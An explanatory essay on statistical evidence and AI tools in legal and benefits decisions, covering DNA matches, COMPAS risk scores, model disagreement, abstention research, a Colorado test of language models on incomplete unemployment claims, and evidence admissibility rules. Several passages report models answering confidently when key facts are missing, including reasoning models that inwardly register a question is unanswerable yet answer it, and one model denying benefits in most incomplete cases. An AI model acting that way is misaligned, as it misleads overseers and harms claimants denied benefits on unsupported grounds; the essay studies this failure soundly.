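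Silva also gives a counterexample to the normic support account. The Jones family has protested at almost every local bullfight for 15 years. Security staff recognize them and nearly always turn them away, so they nearly always sneak in. Photographs show the youngest, Luis, at an event where 700 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, but nobody knows how he got in. If he paid, we would need an explanation of how he got past security, so the evidence seems to give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed. Yet the evidence is mostly about his relatives, and he had never been seen at a bullfight before. Silva tries to save the account by arguing that normic support in such cases comes from character evidence, which is about a person's own dispositions to pursue certain goals. This would make the account more plausible but harder to apply, since a court would need to separate Luis's aims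 from his family's.

Normic support also depends on how a machine usually fails. If a reliable program that reads complete wage records flags an honest claimant, one would look for a fault. But if Michigan's program averaged wages, as claimants alleged, a false accusation against someone who had lost a job mid-quarter was to be expected. A court would need evidence of how the system worked before it could say whether a false flag called for an explanation.

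### The case for relying on frequencies

The intuition that group statistics cannot justify a finding about a person may be wrong. Courts exist partly to reach true verdicts, and all evidence depends on generalizations. The taxi witness, for example, is worth hearing only because people usually see colours correctly. If tracking the truth is understood probabilistically, it depends on how often a method of deciding gives the right answer over many cases, not on what would have happened in one case had the facts been different.

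In the prison yard case, convicting everyone produces one wrong verdict and acquitting everyone produces 99. Even if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting everyone does about a tenth as much harm as acquitting everyone. The rodeo is a much weaker case for relying on statistics. If all 1,000 spectators are sued, 499 verdicts are wrong if the organisers always win and 501 if they always lose. People who object to the organisers always winning may do so because they see that it prevents only two wrong verdicts.

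This way of counting is weak because a rule's accuracy depends on which cases one includes. "Convict everyone in the yard" does not distinguish between the prisoners. But if we add 9,900 townspeople who were nowhere near the prison, the same rule makes one mistake in 10,000 cases. That would be impressive if the townspeople had been serious suspects, but not if investigators had already ruled them out. A vendor can raise a fraud program's accuracy in the same way, by testing it on thousands of claims that nobody would have suspected, so the useful figure is its accuracy on the cases that are in doubt.

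### DNA matches from a database

The dispute matters in practice for cold hits, in which police search a DNA database and find someone they had no other reason to suspect. Smith's account seems to rule out conviction on a cold hit alone, because unrelated people sometimes have the same DNA profile and such a coincidence needs no special explanation. Ross reports Di Bello's worry that the same reasoning would exclude fingerprints. According to Kotsoglou, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales has gone back and forth on whether DNA alone can support a conviction.

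The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *People v. Chubbs*, arose from the prosecution of Martell Chubbs, whom detectives arrested in 2012 for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. A laboratory matched his DNA to a sample from the victim's body and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans had that profile. Prosecutors then sent a slide to a second company, Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculated that such a match was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if Chubbs had left the sample as if an unrelated Black man had. Chubbs asked for the program's source code, arguing that the DNA was the only evidence against him. The appeal court ruled against him on the code but did not decide whether the match was enough to convict. That question never went to trial, because he pleaded no contest in 2016.

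Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, estimate the probability that Chubbs was the source. They start with about 800,000 possible suspects, roughly the number of African-American men in California at the time, and treat each as equally likely. On TrueAllele's figure, the odds that Chubbs was the source are about two trillion to one. But on the laboratory's figure, one would expect about 80 coincidental matches among 800,000 men, so the same calculation gives Chubbs a probability of only about 1.2%. (Chubbs confirmed that he had lived in Long Beach in the 1970s, and a smaller pool of local men would raise this.)

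Schmidt and colleagues assume that TrueAllele's figure is correct and argue that the match is individualized evidence after all. The simplest explanation is that one man left the sample and later had his DNA put on file. The alternative requires two men and an extraordinary coincidence. If the first explanation is clearly the best, its falsehood would need further explanation, as normic support requires. They argue that a match that makes someone only 95% likely to be the source is not individualized evidence, because other people may well match too, so a coincidence would be unremarkable.

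They decline to say at what probability the evidence changes from one kind to the other, and a critic could fairly say they have brought back a threshold. Their argument also depends on the choice of software. Cybergenetics has published results from nine methods on the Chubbs data, with likelihood ratios from ten thousand to 1.62 quintillion. A coincidence is almost incredible at the top of that range but not at the bottom, so one needs good system evidence to know whether the match points to Chubbs in particular.

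Even if the match were certain, it would not show that he was the killer. Schmidt and colleagues assume for simplicity that the source of the DNA committed the murder, but TrueAllele also linked the victim's husband to the sample, with a ratio of 2.82 million.

### Risk scores at sentencing

A recidivism score estimates whether someone will offend in the future, while a DNA match concerns a past event. The best-known American ruling on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis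 scored high on all three of its scales. The accompanying report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. Loomis argued on appeal that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that he could not check the accuracy of COMPAS because the program was secret. He also objected to its use of gender. His expert witness said the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin or another state.

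The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS compares a defendant with a similar group and does not predict the "specific likelihood" that he will reoffend. It still upheld the sentence, because other factors independently supported it and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed it without the scores. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* lists three permitted uses: finding people who could be diverted from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of probation and supervision. A judge may not use a score to set the length or severity of a sentence.

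Judges must also receive warnings with the scores. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* lists four: the program is proprietary, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, studies have raised questions about racial disparities, and such tools need constant retesting. A score must not be the "determinative factor" in the choice between prison and probation.

That last limit is hard to apply, because a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and a score that changes the decision in a close case has determined the result. The rule works better if it means that a judge must have enough other evidence to make the decision reasonable without the score. Even then, the permitted and forbidden uses overlap, because a judge who uses a score to conclude that someone can't be supervised safely in the community has largely decided to send him to prison.

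Schmidt and colleagues think a severe sentence needs individualized evidence that the person will reoffend. They think COMPAS doesn't provide it, because no explanation is needed if someone with a high score stays out of trouble. They contrast the score with a mother's report that her son has spent years taking harder drugs and getting into more conflict with the law. If he suddenly stopped, that would need an explanation.

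Their contrast is less convincing here than in the DNA case. The mother's forecast is also based on what usually happens to people in decline, and some of them recover. Schmidt and colleagues concede that an individualized forecast may not be reliable. If the legal question is itself about risk, as it arguably was in *Addington*, the reoffending rate among similar people is direct evidence. The remaining objection is that it may be unfair to give someone a longer sentence because of what similar people did.

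### A fair share of the burdens

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that a right to be treated as an individual protects a fair distribution of the law's benefits and burdens, not personalized treatment. Statistical tools can tailor a sentence very closely to someone's characteristics and still treat him badly. Crimes committed by other people do not justify imposing extra burdens on someone merely because he resembles those people.

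Jorgensen derives three conditions for using a fact as a predictor in criminal law. People must be able to control it, they must know that the authorities use it, and those who bear any unavoidable extra burden must receive benefits that outweigh it. A poor education or a childhood in an unstable family fails the first condition, but membership of a violent organization could pass.

This explains much of what seems wrong in the rodeo case. The 499 honest spectators would pay twice because of what the others did, and could have avoided it only by staying at home. It also raises a question about DNA databases, since a search can find only people already on file. Schmidt and colleagues note that Black men are greatly overrepresented in American databases. If 1 person in 10,000 shares a profile, Black men would therefore bear far more than their share of the risk of a false match. Almost nobody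 would face that risk if the profile were as rare as TrueAllele's figure suggests.

Jorgensen's account explains the blue bus case less well, because many people think the bus company should win too, even though a company has a weaker claim than a person to be respected as an individual. The control condition would also make predictions less accurate, because it would exclude age, which helps to predict reoffending. But unlike sensitivity or normic support, Jorgensen's conditions can be checked one predictor at a time, and they apply whether or not a score counts as "bare" statistics.

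### Which group and which model

Every person belongs to many groups, and the groups can have very different frequencies. This is the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with another rodeo, at which only 10 of 1,000 people paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if one treats him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Strictly, these numbers prove that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, so with only ten payers, one must have been both. If eleven people had paid, the problem would return.)

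A predictive model selects among such groups automatically, and two models can select different ones, which machine learning researchers call model multiplicity. In this invented example, an agency has 400 past claims, 100 in each cell of the table, and knows how many were fraudulent.

| | Changed address | Same address |
|---|---|---|
| Changed jobs | 60 fraudulent | 30 fraudulent |
| Same job | 30 fraudulent | 0 fraudulent |

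One model uses only job changes. It gives 45% to people who changed jobs (90 of 200) and 15% to everyone else (30 of 200). Another uses only address changes, and gives 45% to people who moved and 15% to everyone else. Both models are calibrated and equally accurate. But a woman who changed jobs and stayed at the same address gets 45% from the first model and 15% from the second. If the agency investigates every claim above 40%, it will investigate her only if it bought the first model.

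Roth and Tolbert show that such disagreements can be greatly reduced if there are enough cases. Their method, from earlier work with Scott Weinstein, uses the disagreement to find mistakes. Suppose two models differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of people, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. If these people are split by which model gives them the higher score, at least one of the two groups contains ε/2 or more of the population. In that group, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be more than ε/2 away from the actual frequency.

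The outcomes in that group reveal which model is wrong. If its scores there are too high or too low by Δ on average, shifting them all by Δ reduces its mean squared error in the group by Δ². Over the whole population, the reduction is more than

(ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8.

Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. By then, the models differ by more than ε for less than a fraction ε of people. Roth and Tolbert estimate that reaching agreement within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases would take on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points if the models started out fairly accurate.

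In the table, 30% of the people who changed jobs but not addresses committed fraud. Each model's estimate for this group is off by 15 points, and the method moves both to 30%. It does the same for people who moved but kept their jobs. The models then agree about everyone, but both still estimate 45% for people who changed jobs and addresses, when the true figure is 60%. The agency therefore also has to check groups on which the models agree.

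The method also needs outcomes for the disputed cases, but a lender does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an agency may never learn whether a claim it did not investigate was fraudulent. Roth and Tolbert accept that they have not solved the problem for a single person. The woman's new score of 30% is the frequency of fraud among 100 people who share two facts with her, and a third fact might change it again. Their result gives an agency a good reason not to choose arbitrarily between two conflicting models, but it does not show that 30% is her own true probability of fraud.

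### Whether more inputs make a score more individual

Adding facts about a person narrows the group they are compared with, but leaves fewer people to learn from. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce over a million possible combinations, so most combinations will match no one in a database of 10,000 people. A model has to fill the gaps by assuming that each fact matters in much the same way for people who differ in other respects. Kotsoglou argues that it makes no sense to keep narrowing the group until only one person is left, because a class with one member no longer supports any generalization.

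More inputs do not always improve accuracy. Jorgensen reports that COMPAS uses up to 137 features and is right about 68% of the time. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple model with seven features did about as well, and so did one that used only date of birth and the number of prior convictions.

The kind of input matters more than the number of inputs. If a claimant secretly worked during a particular week, the work may have produced a pay slip or a bank deposit. A program that finds such a record has found evidence about what she did, even if it reports its result as a probability. Her age, her address and the number of jobs she has had would be the same whether or not she worked that week, so a program that combines a hundred facts like these only describes more precisely the sort of person she is.

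The distinction is imperfect, as Fern's case shows, and a faulty program can misread a deposit. But it gives an agency something to look for before accusing anyone of fraud. The judge who sentenced Loomis could not look for evidence of a crime that had not happened.

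## Missing evidence and the decision to wait

A caseworker who suspects fraud can usually look for more evidence, and a single phone call may settle the matter. She therefore has to judge both whether her evidence is strong enough and whether to look for more before deciding.

### Evidential weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how much of the relevant evidence someone has gathered from which way it points. He called the amount weight. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but either way it increases the evidential weight.

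Suppose an agency wants to know how often a certain kind of fraud flag is right. Statisticians often model such an unknown frequency with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). Each correct flag adds one to a, and each incorrect flag adds one to b. If the agency starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every frequency as equally plausible, and finds that all eight flags it checks are correct, it ends up with Beta(9, 1). If it instead checks 998 flags and finds 899 correct, it ends up with Beta(900, 100).

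| | 8 flags checked | 998 flags checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Beta(9, 1) | Beta(900, 100) |
| Estimated share of flags that are right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% range for that share | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Estimate if the next flag checked is wrong | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If the agency had to act on the next flag at once, it would make the same decision in both columns, because the expected loss from an error depends only on the estimate of 0.90. The columns differ if the agency can check more flags first, because with a threshold of 0.85, one wrong flag would reverse the decision in the first column but not in the second.

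The width of the range is only a rough guide to the weight of the evidence. After one wrong flag, the range in the first column widens to between 0.56 and 0.97, even though the agency now has more evidence. A narrow range also doesn't make up for a file with little case evidence, because the 998 checks are system evidence.

### What another inquiry is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the new evidence. Waiting makes sense if this value exceeds the cost of getting the evidence, including any loss from delay.

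At the hypothetical agency, 180 of 670 flagged claims are fraudulent. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the agency should penalise a claimant only when the probability of fraud is above 0.91. A flag is right only 27% of the time, so on the flags alone the agency should penalise nobody. It would then miss the 180 frauds, a loss of 180 units if each missed fraud counts as one.

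Suppose that calling the employers turns up apparent proof of a hidden job for half of the fraudulent claimants and, through mix-ups, for 1% of the honest ones. A claimant with this result is 95% likely to be fraudulent, so the agency can penalise her. It catches 90 frauds, misses 90 and wrongly accuses about five people, for a total loss of about 140 units. The calls have reduced the loss by about 40 units over 670 claims. If a missed fraud costs the agency $1,000, a call is worth making if it costs less than about $60.

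An inquiry is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the most damaging answer an employer could give were only eight times as common among dishonest claimants as among honest ones, it would raise the probability of fraud to about 75%. The agency would still impose no penalty, so it would have no reason to call the employer unless it planned to combine the answer with other evidence.

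The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that evidence that takes no money or time to gather never makes the expected outcome worse for someone who will use it correctly. On this theory, the only good reasons to stop looking are that more evidence would be too expensive or slow to gather, or would make no difference to the decision.

### Deciding when to stop

The law professor Dale Nance made weight central to a theory of legal proof in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016). In Nance's view, weight determines whether a case is ready for a decision, and the standard of proof then determines who wins on the evidence presented. Judges address weight mostly through rules that push the parties to present the evidence they could reasonably get.

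This view does not require choosing between probability thresholds and the comparison of explanations. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, endorses both with qualifications, using decision theory for the standards of proof and relative plausibility for how people draw conclusions from evidence.

The weight of the evidence explains part of what is wrong with suing a random spectator at the rodeo. The organisers' case rests on a single fact about the crowd, and they could have gathered more evidence by issuing tickets. Weight explains less about the prison yard case, where 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. If no evidence beyond the footage will ever be available, waiting won't help, and a court still has to decide whether 99% is enough.

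Delay also does harm. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. It also cites an estimate that about 7% of injured veterans appealing a disability decision died while waiting. Who is harmed depends on the decision. A claimant waiting for her first payment may be unable to pay the rent, but waiting to decide on a fraud penalty mostly harms the agency, so the agency should be more willing to wait in that case.

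AI might reduce the work of making inquiries, but the early evidence is mixed. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and tested it with eight adjudicators in Colorado. The adjudicators liked it, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with the tool showed no clear preference for them. In any case, much of the delay comes from waiting for people to reply.

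A more basic objection is that evidence is never complete, because there is always another witness or record. Keynes admitted that he saw no evident principle for deciding how much evidence to gather before acting. The value of information provides one in theory, but applying it requires estimating what the unseen evidence would show, and that estimate may itself rest on very little evidence.

Institutions deal with missing evidence by listing the facts a decision needs and setting a time limit. Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge may not refuse to rule on the grounds that the matter is unclear. If the evidence is still insufficient at the end of the case, rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. A US lender can ask an applicant to complete an incomplete application, and an agency can postpone a decision more easily than a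 judge can, but the agency also needs a default for when it gets no answer.

### Selective prediction

In machine learning, abstention means a system makes no decision on a case and instead passes it on or requests more information. The simplest form is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a chosen level. Raising that level usually reduces both the share of cases answered, called coverage, and the error rate among those cases.

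Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases. It is 95% confident in its answer to 400 of them, 80% confident in another 400 and 60% confident in the remaining 200.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 180 | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 20 | 5% |

The best cut-off depends on how bad a referral is compared with an error. The engineer C. K. Chow proved in 1970 that if an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of d, the system should refer a case whenever its chance of error is greater than d. With d at 0.1, it should answer only the 400 cases at 95%. The figure for d has to include the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes, which can be considerable, as it was with Michigan's investigators.

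However, a model can be unsure either because it is likely to get the answer wrong or because the question can't be answered from the information given. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that a model's ordinary confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. Wagner tested five fairly small open models on answerable and unanswerable questions, measuring how well each signal separated the two on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence in their answers scored 0.54 to 0.67, while a simple classifier using their internal activity scored 0.97 to 0.99.

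Much of that second result came from the choice of questions, since a classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions. On these questions, the internal signal's score fell to about 0.7, while the score for the models' confidence was close to chance. The models answered questions with false assumptions just as fluently as sound ones. A caseworker should therefore not take a model's confidence as a sign that the file is complete.

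### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers that contain the true answer at a guaranteed rate. In the basic version, an agency sets aside 999 past claims with known outcomes and does not train the model on them. For each claim, it takes the probability the model gave to the true outcome and subtracts it from 1, so a high number means the model did badly. For a 90% guarantee, it uses the 900th smallest of the 999 numbers as a cut-off.

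When a new claim arrives, the agency calculates this number once for "fraud" and once for "honest", and keeps each outcome whose number is at or below the cut-off. If it keeps both, the model does not separate them at this level, and the agency can treat that as a reason to investigate. Sometimes it keeps neither, which is also a reason to investigate. Over many claims, the outcomes kept will include the true one at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. This requires only that the new claim and the old ones be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population in no special order.

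The guarantee is easy to overinterpret because it covers all claims together, not the decided claims separately. Suppose that 60 of 100 sets contain both outcomes. Those sets cannot be wrong, but they leave their claims undecided. If 10 of the other 40 sets are wrong, the system has met its 90% guarantee, but a quarter of its decisions are mistaken.

The guarantee can also hold when the system fails completely on a small group. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a system that marks every claim "honest" is right 98% of the time and finds no fraud. An agency can fix this by calculating separate cut-offs for fraudulent and honest claims, but that does not give it a guarantee for any one person. If the 999 past files were complete but the new one lacks the employer's reply, the claims are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee does not hold.

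### Whether the file contains an answer

Another approach is to examine the documents a system retrieves. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The documents become sufficient if they also state that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

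A system can use this test on live cases because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. But the answer in the documents may be false. A Michigan file with wages wrongly averaged over the quarter could have been sufficient in this sense.

Joren and colleagues found that models were less likely to abstain when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Documents that looked relevant seem to have been enough to prompt an answer, whether or not they settled the question.

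Models also gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. They had sometimes learned the answer in training, and they could guess on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining every time the documents are insufficient, and combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised accuracy among answered questions by 2 to 10 percentage points. The approach is sensible for a search engine, but a benefit agency should not count a lucky guess about a claimant as a success.

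Two papers from October 2026 refine the idea in nearly opposite directions. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) measure sufficiency by how often a given model answers correctly from given evidence, so the same evidence can be sufficient for one model but not for another. They also show that a model can be calibrated on average and still report confidence that is useless for deciding whether to gather more evidence, such as by ordering more tests. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 90% of the time from the full record and 30% of the time from the first page, but reports 60% confidence in both situations. Its confidence is calibrated on average but doesn't reflect how much the rest of the record improves the diagnosis. Li and colleagues trained models so that confidence rises and falls with the evidence, which cut the mean squared error of the confidence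 scores by up to 60%.

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) requires every necessary fact to appear in the documents. Its method breaks a question into the facts it depends on, searches for each one separately, and answers only if they together yield the answer. To say which of two films came out first, for example, it needs both release dates. When it abstains, it identifies the missing fact. In tests where Zhang had deleted a fact from the collection, it identified the right one in 87.6% of the cases that could be traced.

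Zhang's definition is much closer to what the law requires of a decision about a person. It is also stricter than the usual statistical guarantees, which, as Zhang points out, limit risk over a distribution of questions. But it depends on a correct list of the required facts, which is harder to write for "good cause to quit" than for release dates.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

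*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the broadest test of this. It combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones did hardly any better than small ones. On one set of medical cases, models almost never abstained when they should have.

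Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models abstain 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented the missing information instead. Sometimes their written reasoning included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards definite answers. Instructions describing when to abstain helped.

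The benchmark dates from June 2025, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old, so its scores are poor evidence about current systems. But the pattern has persisted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that seven reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. It also traces the weakness to reasoning training by comparing six pairs of models with and without it. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) takes 8,220 prompts from it to test models trained to reply "I don't know".

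Clear instructions can prevent many unsupported claims in simple cases. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it fell short reduced this to zero.

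This was a small pilot with 30 cases, all written by one author, and error rates were somewhat higher when a stronger model graded the same answers (85% before the instruction and 2% after). The remaining errors were subtler, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. In a benefits case, the same kind of error could turn "the employer thinks she may have been working" into a finding that she was.

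### The Colorado test

Unemployment claims need more judgment than Mohammadi's questions, because the law uses terms such as "unreasonable" and the relevant facts are spread across several requirements. Afane and colleagues, a Stanford team working with Colorado's labor department, wrote 250 questions based on the state's law and its training materials for adjudicators. They left one to four critical facts out of 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was to wait. They gave four systems the legal materials and a standard instruction to reach a clear determination. Then they gave three of the systems stricter instructions to check each legal requirement and defer if a critical fact was missing.

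| System | Complete cases correct, standard | Incomplete cases deferred, standard | Complete cases correct, strict | Incomplete cases deferred, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard instruction, all four systems were fairly good at applying the law to a full set of facts but very bad at detecting missing facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The strict instructions helped all three systems defer, but GPT 5.2 became so cautious that its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

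The team's own method, called SPEC, reached 89% on both kinds of case using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It splits the work between several calls to the model:

1. A search step collects the relevant statutes, case law and official guidance as complete passages, without drawing any conclusions.
2. A first agent turns these into a checklist of legal requirements and other considerations.
3. A second agent compares the checklist with the facts. It marks each item as satisfied, quoting the relevant passage, or as unaddressed, and says whether each gap is critical.
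4. A third agent reviews this work and can overturn it in either direction.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system makes a determination. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts it still needs.

In one example, a worker quits within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under Colorado's rules, an adjudicator considers whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected to it. The guidance adds that the adjudicator should consider whether the cut applied only to her or to everyone in similar jobs, but the case description doesn't say which. The agents have to decide whether this missing fact matters enough to delay the claim. They may not treat missing information as evidence for either side, but they accept any stated fact that nothing else contradicts.

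The separate review seems to matter most. With the second and third agents merged, the system deferred on only 70% of incomplete cases. Prompting a model to reason more elaborately did not achieve the same balance. A model using one such technique, along with instructions to look for gaps, deferred on 96% of incomplete cases but got only 53% of complete ones right.

The test is easier than real adjudication in some respects. The researchers made cases incomplete by deleting facts, whereas real files contain vague statements and disputes over what is relevant. Because SPEC accepts uncontradicted statements, it would accept an employer's false wage report if the claimant never saw it. The questions cover one state, and nobody has tested the method with adjudicators using it interactively. Neither the paper nor its public code reports results for models newer than GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Other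 teams can run newer models on the 250 questions, but without the department's internal guides, which remain private. SPEC decided more readily with Gemini 3 and deferred more readily with GPT 5.2, so an agency would need to retest it after each change of model.

The mix of cases matters as well. Afane and colleagues note that in the trial by Magesh and colleagues, adjudicators asked for more information in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would therefore be even larger in practice. That is true in comparison with the standard set-ups. But if 87% of claims are incomplete, GPT 5.2 with strict instructions would be right 87% of the time overall, only two points behind SPEC, and so would a program that deferred on every claim. (The 87% is itself a rough figure. It comes from 200 claims by people who had quit their jobs, and the eight adjudicators were not a random sample.)

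At that rate, 1,000 claims would include 870 incomplete ones. If SPEC performed as it did in the test, it would decide 11% of these, or about 96, when it should have waited, and would correctly decide about 116 of the 130 complete ones. More than 40% of its decisions would rest on files that lacked a critical fact, even though it handles each kind of case correctly 89% of the time. Some of those decisions would happen to be right. An agency could find the wrong ones by having staff check every determination against its checklist. This may be affordable, since there would be only 210 to 230 determinations per 1,000 claims.

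## When a court will hear a machine's output

When a claimant challenges a fraud finding in court, the agency may offer its program's output as evidence. The judge must first decide whether the output is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all. Sufficiency is the later question of whether the admitted evidence is enough to win the case.

Evidence can pass the first test and fail the second. At the hypothetical agency where 2% of claims are fraudulent, a flag raises the probability of fraud to 27%. That makes the flag relevant under US federal law, which only requires evidence to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. If the agency has also tested the program properly on its own claims, a judge could reasonably admit the flag. But an agency with no other evidence would lose, since 27% is well short of a preponderance. Conversely, a court has good reason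 to exclude the output of a program nobody has tested, even if the program is right 99% of the time.

Courts apply these admissibility rules mainly at trial. Lenders do not have to follow them when deciding on a loan, and agency hearings are usually less strict. The Federal Rules of Evidence also exempt sentencing, where judges often see risk scores.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Technical evidence usually reaches a federal jury through an expert witness, and Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions. The witness must have the right expertise, and the testimony must help the factfinder, rest on "sufficient facts or data", and come from reliable principles and methods that are reliably applied to the case. "Sufficient" describes the basis for the expert's opinion, not the strength of anyone's case. For example, an expert with ample data may conclude that a claim is probably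 honest.

Many courts used to leave these requirements for the jury to weigh when deciding how much to believe the expert. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives this as the reason a 2023 amendment wrote the standard of proof into the rule (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The party calling the expert must now convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The preponderance standard again applies, but to the reliability of the method instead of the truth of the claim. The amendment also stressed that the opinion must stay within what the method can support. An expert whose program gives a 27% chance of fraud should not testify that the claimant committed it.

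Courts judge a method's reliability using a list from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 U.S. Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method can pass without satisfying every item.

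### What a trained model would have to show

For a model trained on past cases, "sufficient facts or data" could refer to the file on the current case or to the training data. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor, discussed both in an April memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). One draft of the committee's guidance applied the phrase to the information entered to get the output. Under that draft, judges would also consider whether the training data represented the population in the case. Wages wrongly averaged over a quarter would fail the check on the information entered, even if the training data were perfect.

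The hypothetical fraud program flags only a small share of honest claims, but where fraud is rare, most of the claims it flags are honest. A judge therefore needs to know how often the program flags honest claims, how often it misses fraud, and roughly how common fraud is among the claims in question.

Testing has to involve people and conditions like those in the case. Police in St. Louis arrested and jailed a man largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. They had searched a database that consisted mostly of people of colour with traffic tickets. If the real culprit was not in it, the program could only have matched someone innocent, however well it had performed on a test where the right face was always present. (In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a 2025 ruling, the court let him sue the department for failing to train its officers. It was not deciding whether a jury could hear about the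 match.)

Peer review is harder for commercial models. In a 2025 article included in the same Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney found little independent evaluation of AI programs used in the justice system, partly because vendors keep their code secret. They knew of no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*. Even a good published study may describe a version that the vendor has since replaced.

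Judges also look at how the expert used the tool. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, an expert on patent damages relied on two commercial scoring tools. The court excluded his testimony because he could not explain how the first calculated its scores and did not justify giving equal value to every input of the second. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The court asked Copilot the same question several times and got a different number each time. Another court admitted the testimony of an engineer who had used ChatGPT only to confirm a report he had already finished. Rule 702 seems to work reasonably well when the other side can question an expert.

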